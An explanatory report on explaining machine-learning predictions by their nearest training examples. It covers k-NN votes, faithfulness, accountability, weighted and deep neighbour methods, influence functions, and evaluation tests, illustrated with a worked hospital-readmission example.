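# Nearest training examples as explanations of predictions: diagnosis, accountability and privacy

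## What it means to explain a prediction by its nearest training examples

Many computer systems learn to make predictions from past cases with known outcomes. A hospital might use one to predict readmission, which means that a patient returns within a month of going home. One way to explain such a prediction is to show the past cases that most resemble the new one. If the system predicts that a patient will be readmitted, the explanation might show three similar past patients, two of whom came back. Computer scientists call these past cases the nearest neighbours of the new case. A neighbour explanation displays them, usually with their outcomes.

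In *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, Chen and Shah (2018) argue in a single paragraph that neighbours help practitioners see why a method goes wrong and which data drive a prediction, and that this matters a great deal in fields like healthcare. How far that holds depends on how the computer measures similarity and what role, if any, the displayed cases played in the prediction, neither of which is visible to someone shown only the neighbours.

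### Data, distance and the vote

A training example is one of the labelled cases used to build a model. The label is the answer, here whether the patient came back, and the rest of the record is a list of measurements, or features. Builders keep some labelled cases out of training. They use one set, the validation data, to find and correct the model's errors, and another, the test data, to estimate how often the finished model errs. Terms vary by field. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society to the rules for radiological devices, calls the data for comparing candidate models "tuning data".

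The features define a feature space. If each patient has two measurements, the space is like a sheet of graph paper and each patient is a point on it. Two hundred measurements make a space of two hundred dimensions, but the arithmetic works the same way. The usual distance is Euclidean, the length of the straight line between two points. Images and text don't come with ready-made measurements, so engineers often use a neural network to produce them. The network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and the numbers in one of the inner layers can serve as coordinates. A feature space learned this way is called an embedding. Two X-rays are close together in it if the network has turned them into similar lists of numbers, though a radiologist might not consider them similar.

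The k-nearest-neighbour rule, k-NN for short, predicts straight from the distances. It ranks all the training examples by their distance from the new case, keeps the k closest, and takes the majority label. Write Y₁ for the label of the closest training example, Y₂ for the next closest and so on, with 1 for readmitted and 0 for not readmitted. The rule predicts readmission when

(Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ) / k ≥ 1/2.

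Chen and Shah trace the nearest-neighbour idea to the *Book of Optics*, which Alhazen wrote in the early eleventh century. Fix and Hodges formalised the version with k neighbours in a 1951 technical report. Alhazen used only one neighbour, and his method gave no answer when the new object was too unlike everything already known. The modern rule always finds k neighbours, however far away they are, so there are always examples to display.

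Five past patients each have two invented scores out of ten, one for frailty and one for severity of illness. The new patient scores 4 on both, and so is at the point (4, 4).

| Patient | Frailty, severity | Outcome | Distance from new patient | Distance with severity multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5) | readmitted | 1 | 5 |
| B | (6, 4) | readmitted | 2 | 2 |
| C | (4, 1) | not readmitted | 3 | 15 |
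| D | (8, 4) | not readmitted | 4 | 4 |
| E | (4, 9) | not readmitted | 5 | 25 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are A, B and C, and the vote is two to one for readmission. With k = 5, all five training patients vote and the prediction flips to no readmission, three to two, as it would for any new patient. Chen and Shah describe the choice of k as a balance, because with too few neighbours the prediction depends on chance quirks in individual labels, and with too many it draws on cases too far away to be informative.

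Suppose next that the hospital starts to record severity out of fifty instead of ten. The patients are the same, but every gap in severity is now five times as large, and the three nearest are B, D and A, in that order. The vote is still two to one for readmission, so a doctor who looked only at the prediction would not notice the change. The evidence on the screen, however, now includes D, the frailest patient, instead of C, the one with the mildest illness. Both displays accurately record which patients the rule used.

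Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, give a similar illustration with two cases and use the effect deliberately, stretching the axis of a feature that matters more to a prediction before looking for neighbours. No scale is neutral, since leaving severity on a ten-point scale also fixes how much a point of severity counts relative to a point of frailty. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) favours k-NN because its outputs can usually be traced to the exact data behind them. It gives the same warning about scales and adds that irrelevant features can badly reduce accuracy.

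### What Chen and Shah claim

Chen and Shah list interpretability as one of four reasons why nearest neighbour methods have stayed popular, along with flexibility, speed and few assumptions. They cite no experiments in this passage, and the theorems in their monograph are about error rates. The passage contains several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

To diagnose mistakes, a practitioner takes the validation cases that the method got wrong, looks at the neighbours of each, and tries to see why those neighbours tend to have the wrong labels. This "often gives clues" to a better feature space or distance. Suppose that the new patient in the example stayed well at home. The practitioner pulls the full records of A and B, who outvoted C, and finds that both lived alone, while the new patient lives with family. The two scores don't capture this difference,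 so the feature space may lack a feature. This is a guess from two records, and to test it the practitioner has to add the feature and count the errors on the validation data again.

Chen and Shah also write that, when the method works well, the neighbours "tell us which training data points are driving the prediction". This is nearly true by definition for k-NN itself, since with k = 3 the labels of A, B and C go into the sum and those of D and E do not. But knowing which data drove a prediction may explain little to a reader. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) call this the "data perspective" and consider it impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which of them matter. In their example, a one-neighbour system correctly reads a handwritten 4 because the closest training image is also a 4, which is true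 but not very enlightening. A different analysis of the same system finds that changing 13 of the 784 pixels would turn the answer into a 9, and those pixels show where the two digits differ in shape. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) classes k-NN as a transparent model but has a similar reservation, that with complex features or a complex distance only the procedure remains transparent.

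The last claim is that interpretability is vital where people demand "a high burden of proof" before they let software influence high-stakes decisions. In a well-known medical case, recounted in the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a team trained several models on the same records of pneumonia patients. A neural network was the most accurate, but the team decided that it was too dangerous to use on real patients because they did not understand what it had learned. They were alarmed by a less accurate model that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. As Lipton explained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), asthmatics did die less often, but because they received more aggressive treatment, which they would have lost if a system had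 classed them as low-risk.

Accuracy on held-out records could not expose the problem because those records contained the same pattern. The nearest training examples might not have exposed it either. For an asthmatic with pneumonia, the screen would have shown earlier asthmatics who survived. These records would have been genuine and correctly retrieved, but they would have supported a dangerous conclusion. A doctor would have caught the error only by knowing, or reading in the record, how those patients had been treated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nonetheless lists "relevant input examples from data" as one form of explanation in its digital health glossary, which has no legal force.

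### Cases that decide and cases that illustrate

Neighbour explanations grew out of case-based reasoning, a way of building AI systems. According to *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City*, Roger Schank and his students introduced the approach, and its early models date from the start of the 1980s. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the standard cycle, in which the system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises the solution where it does not fit, and retains the result for next time. The retrieved case explains the system's answer because the answer came from it. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) adds that people consider these systems naturally transparent because human experts sometimes reason from precedent too, but that researchers have not tested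 this claim extensively on users.

Neural networks could predict accurately, but they didn't supply similar past cases to explain their predictions. In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to find such cases. Their network predicted death from pneumonia, representing each patient as a list of numbers in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. The method computes the Euclidean distance between a new patient's list and that of every training patient, then shows the doctor the closest. On this measure, two patients are similar if the network represents them similarly, whatever their raw measurements. Brandsæter and Glad report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that Caruana's group thought this especially useful in medicine because medical training and practice emphasize studying cases. Keane and Kenny note that the 1999 paper contained no detailed results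 on how well the method worked and no trials with users.

At about the same time, Shin and colleagues in South Korea reached a similar idea by another route. They kept the original features and weighted them by their importance to the network. In one version, they measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and averaging the change in the prediction over the training set. Nugent and Cunningham later made the weights specific to each query. They made small changes to the query's features, fitted a linear approximation to the model's outputs, and used its coefficients as the weights. In a 2019 survey of this literature, Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 21 distinct systems that used neighbours to explain a separate neural network. They counted fewer than five papers with adequate user testing.

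Lipton calls the method explanation by example and classes it as post hoc, meaning that it extracts further information from a finished model without necessarily showing how the model works. In his example, a model classifies a tumour as malignant because, to the model, it looks a lot like certain other tumours. What such an explanation tells us depends on what "because" means. At least three different arrangements could produce a screen that shows a prediction of readmission above the records of A, B and C.

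A k-NN system makes its prediction by a vote among the neighbours' labels. If someone corrects neighbour A's label to "not readmitted", the prediction changes immediately.

In post hoc retrieval, a different kind of model makes the prediction, and software then searches the training set for similar cases. A, B and C helped shape that model, as did every other training example, but the model does not look them up when it makes a prediction. Correcting A's label has no effect until someone retrains the model, and may have little effect even then. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) says that how training cases shape the choices of neural networks "remains unclear". It recovers some case structure from inside networks and works out when an interpretation based on past cases agrees with the network's own decision.

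The displayed cases can also come from a reference library, which need not overlap with the training data. A hospital might buy a model that a vendor trained elsewhere and have it display similar patients from the hospital's own archive. If A, B and C are in the archive but were never in the training data, they had no part in the prediction, though they may still be useful. Lipton himself notes that a diagnosis model can inform a doctor by pointing to similar cases, even if this doesn't explain how the model works.

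An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's output depended on, not just something plausible. "Similar past patients" would be an accurate heading for that screen under all three arrangements. "Reasons for this prediction" is safe only for the k-NN system, where the displayed labels provably determined the result. Lipton warns that people may tune post hoc methods, deliberately or not, until they produce plausible but misleading explanations. All three arrangements also show real people's records to someone else, which puts those people's privacy at risk.

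### Diagnosis and accountability

In this report, diagnosis means finding out why a model makes errors so that someone can repair it. The person doing this is usually a developer who has the validation data, knows the right answers, and can change something and measure again. An explanation is useful to the developer if it points towards a real defect, such as a wrong label, a missing feature, a badly scaled distance or a gap in the training data. Even a hint is useful, because the developer can check it.

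Keane and Kenny show a case where the nearest training examples give a good hint. A network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the training images retrieved for it were labelled 0 but looked like 6s, which makes those images suspect. Such hints can also mislead. Poché and colleagues imagine a person who sees two objects, both red and round, and thinks the model matched them by colour when it had used shape. A developer who made that mistake would try to fix the wrong feature.

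Accountability means that a person affected by a decision, or a reviewer acting for that person, can find out what the decision rested on and challenge it. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, set a standard for this after a series of meetings between lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and it should answer at least one of these questions:

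- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The records of A, B and C do not list any factors, and they do not show what would have happened if the new patient had been less frail. Neighbours look better suited to the question about similar cases, but that question is about how the hospital treated A, B and C, whereas the training labels record what happened to them. If the hospital sends a nurse to the home of everyone with a predicted readmission, a patient who got no visit would want to know which similar patients got one, but the training labels do not contain that information.

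Lipton, discussing European rules under which people could contest automated decisions, sets out two further conditions. The explanation must give clear reasoning based on claims that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. A k-NN system can meet both. Anyone with access to the data can recompute the distances, discover that a clerk entered A's outcome wrongly, and run the vote again. With post hoc retrieval, the patient might prove the same error without affecting the prediction, because the model did not use A's record when making it.

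A lack of faithfulness therefore affects the two users differently. The developer loses some time on a false lead and discovers the mistake at the next round of validation. The patient has no later check that would reveal it, and usually has less knowledge with which to judge the examples. Nugent and Cunningham observed that similarity measures can incorporate a good deal of expert knowledge, which simple systems assume the user shares, so a novice may not see why a retrieved case is relevant.

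## When the displayed neighbours are the actual reason

Like plain k-NN, several newer methods compute their answers from training examples they can display, using a vote among those examples inside or at the end of a neural network. It is still not obvious which neighbour mattered, because that depends on how the system combines the labels. Most of these systems also use more examples than anyone would want to read.

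### Votes and weights

The k-NN vote counts all k neighbours equally and ignores everyone else. A long-established alternative lets every training example vote, but gives closer ones more weight. The score for a label is its share of the total weight:

P(readmitted) = (total weight of readmitted patients) / (total weight of all patients).

Suppose the weight is exp(−distance), so each extra point of distance divides a patient's weight by about 2.7. The five past patients A to E were at distances 1 to 5 from the new patient, and only A and B were readmitted. A has 64% of the weight, B has 23%, and C, D and E share the remaining 13%. The score for readmission is 0.87, which agrees with the two-to-one vote when k = 3.

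The two rules respond differently when someone changes the data:

| Change | Vote with k = 3 | Weighted score for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| None | readmitted, 2 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Delete A | not readmitted, 2 to 1 | 0.64 |
| Delete B | not readmitted, 2 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Change A's outcome to "not readmitted" | not readmitted, 2 to 1 | 0.23 |
| Change B's outcome to "not readmitted" | not readmitted, 2 to 1 | 0.64 |

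If A is deleted, D becomes one of the three nearest neighbours and the vote flips. The weighted model still predicts readmission, because B has most of the remaining weight. Deleting or relabelling either A or B changes the vote's result. No single deletion changes the weighted model's prediction, and relabelling a single patient changes it only if that patient is A. Chen and Shah's phrase about data "driving the prediction" fits both systems, and both could display the same three records.

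The rules also differ in how many cases a reader needs to see. A's record alone settles the weighted prediction, since the other four patients could not outweigh it even if they all had the opposite outcome. Both A's and B's records are needed to settle the vote. In general, (k + 1)/2 neighbours that agree settle a two-way vote, or three when k = 5 and 38 when k = 75.

A display that gives only each neighbour's percentage share of the weight also hides how close the neighbours are. If all five patients were ten points further away, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the score would still be 0.87, even though none of the five would resemble the new patient any more.

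### Putting the vote inside a neural network

An ordinary classification network ends by multiplying its embedding of the case by learned weights to get a score for each label. Researchers have replaced this last step with some kind of vote among the training examples.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace the network's final layer with a weighted vote over the whole training set. A training example at distance d from the input in the embedding gets the weight exp(−d²). During training, they predict the label of each example in a small batch from the others in the batch, and adjust the network to reduce the errors. The formula for the weights is fixed, so the network has to learn an embedding in which that formula works well.

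They compared this model with an ordinary network of the same size on nine datasets of tables, images and text. On eight of them, the accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points. On the ninth, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, the weighted model was 1.4 points worse, at 76.0% against 77.4%. The weighted model also took about 50% longer for each pass through the training data.

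Card and colleagues also check whether the nearest training examples are close to the input. They add up the raw weights behind a label, before converting them to shares, and compare the total with the totals for held-out cases. A low total means that even the closest examples are far away. For example, their model correctly recognised a picture of wide-legged trousers, but with little support, because most of the trousers in the training data had narrow legs. Without this check, the shares can mislead badly, because the weighted model, like other deep networks, tended to give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything it had trained on.

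A simpler approach leaves the trained network unchanged. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) store the list of numbers that the network's next-to-last layer produces for each training example. They then run a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, on those lists. One version is plain k-NN with k = 5 and equal votes. They tried it with three language models on two tasks, spotting toxic statements and judging how the meanings of two sentences are related. Accuracy rose or fell by less than 1%.

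The kind of error also changed, which that average does not show. With one model, DeBERTa, the k-NN wrapper caught 5.6% fewer of the toxic statements than the original network, but a larger share of the statements it flagged were toxic. Anyone who adopts a wrapper for its explanations should therefore check which kinds of error it makes as well as its accuracy.

The wrapper's prediction can also differ from the underlying network's. Su and colleagues state that the neighbours explain the wrapper's decisions, not the network's. A hospital that acted on the network's prediction but displayed the wrapper's neighbours would again be relying on post hoc retrieval.

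*GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote that discards redundant neighbours. For each new case, the method retrieves the 50 closest training examples and looks for the mixture of them that best reconstructs the case, with no negative weights. Most weights come out as zero, because an example that lies directly behind a closer one adds little. In the five-patient example, D lies directly behind B, and E directly behind A, so D and E would drop out. The remaining weights, scaled to add up to one, determine the prediction. The resulting list of neighbours is short but includes every example that contributed to the vote.

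### Neighbours at every layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, introduced, looks for neighbours throughout the network. Each layer produces its own list of numbers for an input, so each layer has its own idea of which training examples are close. The method works as follows:

1. Run the new case through the network and record the output of every layer.
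2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs, using a fast approximate search.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare that count with the counts for a set of held-out cases and their true labels. The score for the label is the proportion of held-out cases with at least as many dissenting neighbours.
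5. Predict the label with the highest score, and report that score as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose the network has four layers, so that 300 neighbours vote, and 12 of them disagree with the label "stop sign". If 40% of the held-out cases had 12 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility of "stop sign" is 0.4. Fewer disagreeing neighbours can never lower the credibility, so the predicted label is the one with the most votes across all the layers, apart from ties. The held-out cases are used only to measure how unusual that amount of disagreement is.

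Accuracy barely changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The difference was larger on inputs the network had not been trained for, such as distorted images or objects from unknown classes. Credibility fell below 10% on these, while the ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

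The comparison is less one-sided on normal test images. Papernot and McDaniel concede that the ordinary network's confidence appears at first to track accuracy more closely than credibility does. But they argue that the network's confidence is above 80% for almost every image, while credibility varies across the whole range and so separates easy images from hard ones.

The method is hard to use as an explanation because nobody will look through 300 pictures. A viewer could look at a few neighbours from one layer, but would then see only a fraction of the vote.

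### How much can a system leave out?

Su and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off. If a system shows every training example it used for a prediction, the explanation is faithful but may overwhelm the reader. Showing only some of them makes the explanation simpler but less faithful. Using fewer examples to make the prediction keeps the explanation short and faithful, but may make the prediction less accurate.

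The five patients show how a shortened list can mislead. With k = 5, all five vote and the prediction is no readmission, by three to two. If the screen has room for only the three nearest, it shows A, B and C, two of whom were readmitted, so they appear to contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest choosing the nearest examples whose majority matches the prediction, which here could mean showing A, C and D. That majority would match only because the system had left out B, the second-closest patient, who was readmitted. For someone judging whether the prediction is sound, the list that appears to contradict it is more informative, because it shows how close the vote was.

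Card and colleagues measured how often a short list of the nearest examples gives the same label as the full weighted vote. On five of their nine datasets, the single nearest example agreed with the full vote at least 95% of the time. Short lists were less reliable on the others. For questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the five nearest examples agreed with the full vote 84% of the time, and the nearest hundred only 89%. On the forest data, the nearest hundred agreed 83% of the time.

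Agreement is also a limited test, because a short list may point to the right label even though the examples left off it have enough combined weight to change the result. Card and colleagues found that most test cases needed a "substantial proportion" of the nearest training examples before the rest could no longer change the prediction. The four pictures in their sample explanations therefore accurately show which examples have the most weight, but they usually do not determine the output.

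Su and colleagues found something similarly surprising in the wrapper boxes when they counted how many training examples they would have to remove before a prediction changed. With k = 5, the median was 211 for toxic statements and 77.5 for sentence pairs, even though only five examples vote on each prediction. When those five are removed, the next five nearest replace them, and in an embedding trained on the labels these usually have the same label.

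The displayed neighbours are still the reason for the prediction in the sense that their labels went into the sum, but this does not mean the system would have decided differently without them. Su and colleagues note that a high number can be a sign of robustness, but it also makes the decision harder to audit, because the evidence is spread over hundreds of records and the user sees only five of them.

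### Can the reader check it?

The builder of a k-NN system knows that its neighbours are the real reason for a prediction, but an outsider sees only predictions and explanations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) examines how far an outsider could test faithfulness by observing the system, and defines two measures for doing so.

Write f(x) for the prediction on case x and e(x) for the explanation that comes with it. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same prediction:

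consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ).

Sufficiency is the same probability for every case to which the explanation applies, including those for which the system gave a different explanation:

sufficiency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ).

In their example, a program labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and explains that it contains a zebra. Consistency requires that other photographs with the explanation "contains a zebra" also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency requires the same label for every photograph that contains a zebra, even one the program explained by pointing to a baobab tree. In both formulas x′ is a random case from those the system is used on, so a score measured at one hospital may not hold at another.

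When k-NN is both the model and the explanation, consistency is 1, since two patients with the same three neighbours must get the same vote. Sufficiency is harder to define because it is not obvious when a neighbour "applies" to a new case. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two definitions for the simplest system, where only the nearest example counts.

On the first definition, A applies to a patient if A is that patient's nearest neighbour. This follows the rule exactly, but nobody can check it without the whole set of examples. A doctor could correctly recompute the distance to A from the records on the screen, but to confirm that A is the nearest, she would also have to know that the system had not left out a closer patient, F, with a different outcome.

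On the second definition, A applies to anyone within a fixed distance. This is easy to check, but it no longer guarantees that the system will predict A's outcome. If the limit is 3.5 points, A applies to a patient with a frailty of 4 and a severity of 2, who is 3 points away. But this patient is only 1 point from C, so the system uses C and predicts no readmission.

An outsider could instead collect many predictions and estimate the two measures. The same explanation has to appear at least twice for this to work, so the number of cases needed grows with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues tested a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, all perfectly faithful, and needed 4,300 cases before their estimate reached 0.9. Neighbours can be much more varied, since there are about 166 million ways to choose three records from a thousand, although many of those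 combinations would never occur. In the researchers' k-NN experiments, the number of cases needed rose with both k and the size of the training set.

If no explanation ever repeats, it is impossible to test from outside whether the explanations are faithful. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explainers. The first gives every case a different explanation and is perfectly faithful. The second pairs cases with opposite predictions and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are only 0.5. With infinitely many possible cases, a finite sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the two explainers look identical. A reader therefore has to verify the faithfulness of a neighbour display from the data and the code, or take it on trust.

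### Which features mattered

Even a reader with full access may not learn what about the new patient led to the prediction. Barceló and colleagues restate their complaint about lists of neighbours as two precise questions.

An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of the new case's features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case that gets a different prediction, preferably with the smallest possible change.

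With two features and k = 3, both can be worked out by hand. If the new patient's frailty stays at 4, the prediction is readmission for any severity from 0 to 10, and the same is true for any frailty if severity stays at 4. Each score is therefore a sufficient reason by itself, and either is an equally good answer to the question of which one mattered. A counterfactual therefore has to change both scores. For example, a patient with a frailty of 6 and a severity of 2 has B, C and D as nearest neighbours, and the prediction is no readmission. Any of this would be hard to guess from the records of A, B and C.

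Realistic numbers of features require a computer, and Barceló and colleagues establish how hard the computation is. In the table, "fast" means that, for any fixed k, the computing time grows moderately with the size of the data. "Hard" means that the problem belongs to a family with no known method that is fast in every case.

| How the system measures distance | Find a counterfactual within a given distance | Check whether some features are a sufficient reason | Find the smallest sufficient reason |
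|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | fast | fast | hard |
| Sum of the differences in each feature | hard | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | hard |
| Number of yes/no features that differ | hard | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | hard |

The Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two training examples form a flat surface. The region where the system gives a particular answer is therefore made up of blocks with flat sides, which standard optimisation methods can search quickly. With the sum of differences, the boundaries bend. Even in the Euclidean case, the time needed rises steeply as k grows, and Barceló and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

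The proof that the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find translates a well-known hard problem into k-NN. The problem is to place guards at as few junctions on a road map as possible so that every road has a guard on at least one end. Each junction becomes a yes/no feature. Each road becomes a negative training example with "yes" for only its two junctions, plus two positive examples, each with "yes" for only one of those junctions. The new case has "no" everywhere, and with k = 1 its prediction is positive. Fixing a set of features at "no" guarantees this prediction exactly when every road touches at least one of the fixed junctions. A fast way to find the smallest sufficient reason would therefore also be a fast way to place the guards, and nobody has found one.

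Hardness results describe the worst case, and real cases can be easier to solve. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers on a laptop. They judge that explanations are practical to compute for hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training examples, but many medical archives are far larger.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, give an approximate answer that takes much less computation. They start from the fact that a k-NN vote goes to the label that first reaches (k + 1)/2 examples as one moves outward from the new case. With k = 3, the second readmitted patient is B, at distance 2, and the second who stayed well is D, at distance 4, so readmission wins.

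The difference in squared distance is 4² − 2² = 12, and it can be divided among the features. B and D have the same severity score, so all 12 points come from frailty. The full method averages over several examples around the decisive pair and takes about as much computation as two predictions. Bley and colleagues tested it by removing features in order of their estimated importance and measuring how soon the prediction changed. Their method did better than common techniques that treat the model as a black box.

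This answer and the finding that severity alone guarantees the prediction are both correct, though they seem to conflict. Bley and colleagues divide up the margin by which the actual patient's prediction won, while a sufficient reason covers all patients who share a particular score. A doctor who saw only "main factor: frailty" on a screen could not tell which kind of explanation it was.

### The vote is transparent but the distance is not

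All of this assumes that the features mean something, as frailty and severity do. The coordinates of an embedding usually have no clear meaning, so a sufficient reason for a wrapper box's decision would be a list of positions in the network's output, such as 12, 87 and 301, which no doctor could interpret. Card and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own model, where it remains difficult to explain why training examples got their particular weights.

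In one of their examples, the input was a Stack Overflow question about saving data from an "editable division", a part of a web page. Its closest training examples included one about passing data to a function in Matlab, a language for numerical computing. Perhaps the network matched them because both involve moving data around, but a reader can't confirm that from the weights. Here the weights were low, which gave the reader a reason for doubt that a high weight would not have given.

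Card and colleagues trained a version of the network with a two-dimensional embedding, so that all the training images fit on one flat map and a viewer can see where a new image lands. On pictures of clothing, this version was slightly less accurate but produced a sensible layout, with the footwear grouped together. Distances on such a map show which images the network treats as similar, but not what in the pictures makes it do so.

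The embedding can also change while the voting rule stays the same. Bolević and colleagues tested their method on graphs of chemical compounds, using two saved versions of the network from training. On the version that had done best on validation data, the vote beat the ordinary final layer, in one comparison by 82.7% to 77.9%. On the version from the end of training, it generally did worse. This small study used only one dataset, but it shows that the accuracy of a transparent vote depends on an embedding that the vote doesn't explain.

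The training examples also helped to create that embedding. Su and colleagues counted how many examples they had to remove to change a decision, but they did not retrain the network, which had learned from all of those examples. In a hospital with such a system, deleting A's record would remove A's vote at once. Any effect A had on how the network measures similarity between patients would remain until someone retrained it, and the list of voting neighbours does not show how large that effect was.

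## Tests of examples retrieved for neural networks

Most neural networks in use predict from parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, rather than by a vote among training examples. Explaining their predictions with examples therefore requires post hoc retrieval. Whoever builds the search has to choose whether to look for training examples that the model represents as similar to the new case or for those whose absence from the training data would have changed the output. The size of that change is the example's influence.

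### Similar patients and influential patients

Suppose the hospital replaces the vote with a formula, fitted to the same five patients by linear regression:

score = 0.62 − 0.034 × frailty − 0.010 × severity

A score of at least 0.5 predicts readmission. The new patient, at (4, 4), scores 0.45, so the prediction is no readmission. Each patient's record helped to set the formula's three numbers, although the formula doesn't contain any of the records. The hospital can find out how much each record mattered by deleting one patient's record at a time and fitting the formula again.

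| Patient deleted | Distance from new patient | New patient's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.45 | |
| A | 1 | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| C | 3 | 1.43 | +0.99 |
| D | 4 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| E | 5 | 0.89 | +0.44 |

A similarity display with room for three patients would show A, B and C. An influence display would show C, E and A. E resembles the new patient least, yet deleting E flips the prediction and deleting A does not. C and E have the lowest and highest severity in the data, so they largely determine how the score slopes with severity, and that slope affects everyone's prediction. (The score can exceed 1 because nothing in a linear formula prevents it.)

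A training example can also be very similar to the new case but have little effect on the prediction. If the archive held ten patients almost identical to A, all ten would be very similar to the new patient, but deleting one would hardly change the prediction because the other nine would remain.

### The formulas and what they cost

For a neural network, a similarity search starts from a list of numbers φ(x) that describes case x, usually the output of a hidden layer. The software compares it with the list for each training example z, by one of two common measures:

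squared distance = ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖²

cosine = φ(x)·φ(z) / (‖φ(x)‖ × ‖φ(z)‖)

The cosine compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their magnitudes. Either way, each training example has to go through the network once, and after that the software only searches the stored lists.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the simplest formula for influence, which it traces to work by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982:

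influence of z on x = (loss on x after retraining without z) − (loss on x with all the data)

The loss measures how wrong the model is about x, so a positive influence means z helped. If the right answer for x is not yet known, the model's own prediction can be used instead. Measuring the influence of all n training examples requires training n + 1 models.

Influence functions estimate the same change without retraining. They come from classical statistics, and Koh and Liang revived them for machine learning in 2017. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is

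influence of z on x ≈ g(x) · H⁻¹ · g(z).

Here g(x) is the gradient, a list of how much the loss on x would change with a slight change to each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that the derivation makes the unrealistic assumption that training ran until the parameters settled completely, and that the Hessian is impractical to compute and invert for modern networks. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

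Many methods therefore simplify the Hessian or drop it. Dropping it reduces influence to g(x)·g(z), the dot product of two gradients. Influence is then another measure of similarity, with gradients as the coordinates.

### Three tests from 2020

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 such measures. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, and repeated every test ten times, drawing 500 test cases each time. The work is old for this field, and its networks were small by current standards.

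The randomisation test checks whether the retrieved examples depend on the model. It compares two rankings of the training examples by similarity to a test case, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random parameters. If the rankings are much the same, the similarity measure does not reflect what the network learned.

In the identical-class test, the top-ranked training example must have the label the model predicted. Otherwise, the explanation could use a picture of a dog to justify the prediction "cat".

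The identical-subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two large ones, so that cats and trucks might both belong to class A. They trained a model to tell A from B, then checked whether the top-ranked example for a cat was another cat and not a truck. Here are the averages for eight of the measures:

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
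|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | passed | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 87% | 74% |
| Influence function | passed | 37% | 31% |
| Influence function, ignoring length | passed | 78% | 66% |
| Gradients, counting length | passed | 70% | 40% |
| Gradients, cosine | passed | 99.6% | 75% |

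Measures on raw inputs fail the randomisation test automatically because they don't use the network. More surprisingly, the cosine over all hidden layers also failed. On two datasets, its rankings had a correlation above 0.7 with those from the random network. The examples it found looked sensible, so a person who saw only those examples would have had no reason to suspect the failure.

Comparing examples by the last hidden layer, as Caruana's group did in 1999, worked well for retrieving examples of the right class, but it found the right subclass only about as often as comparing raw inputs did. More than a third of the time, the example retrieved as most similar came from a different subclass with the same label.

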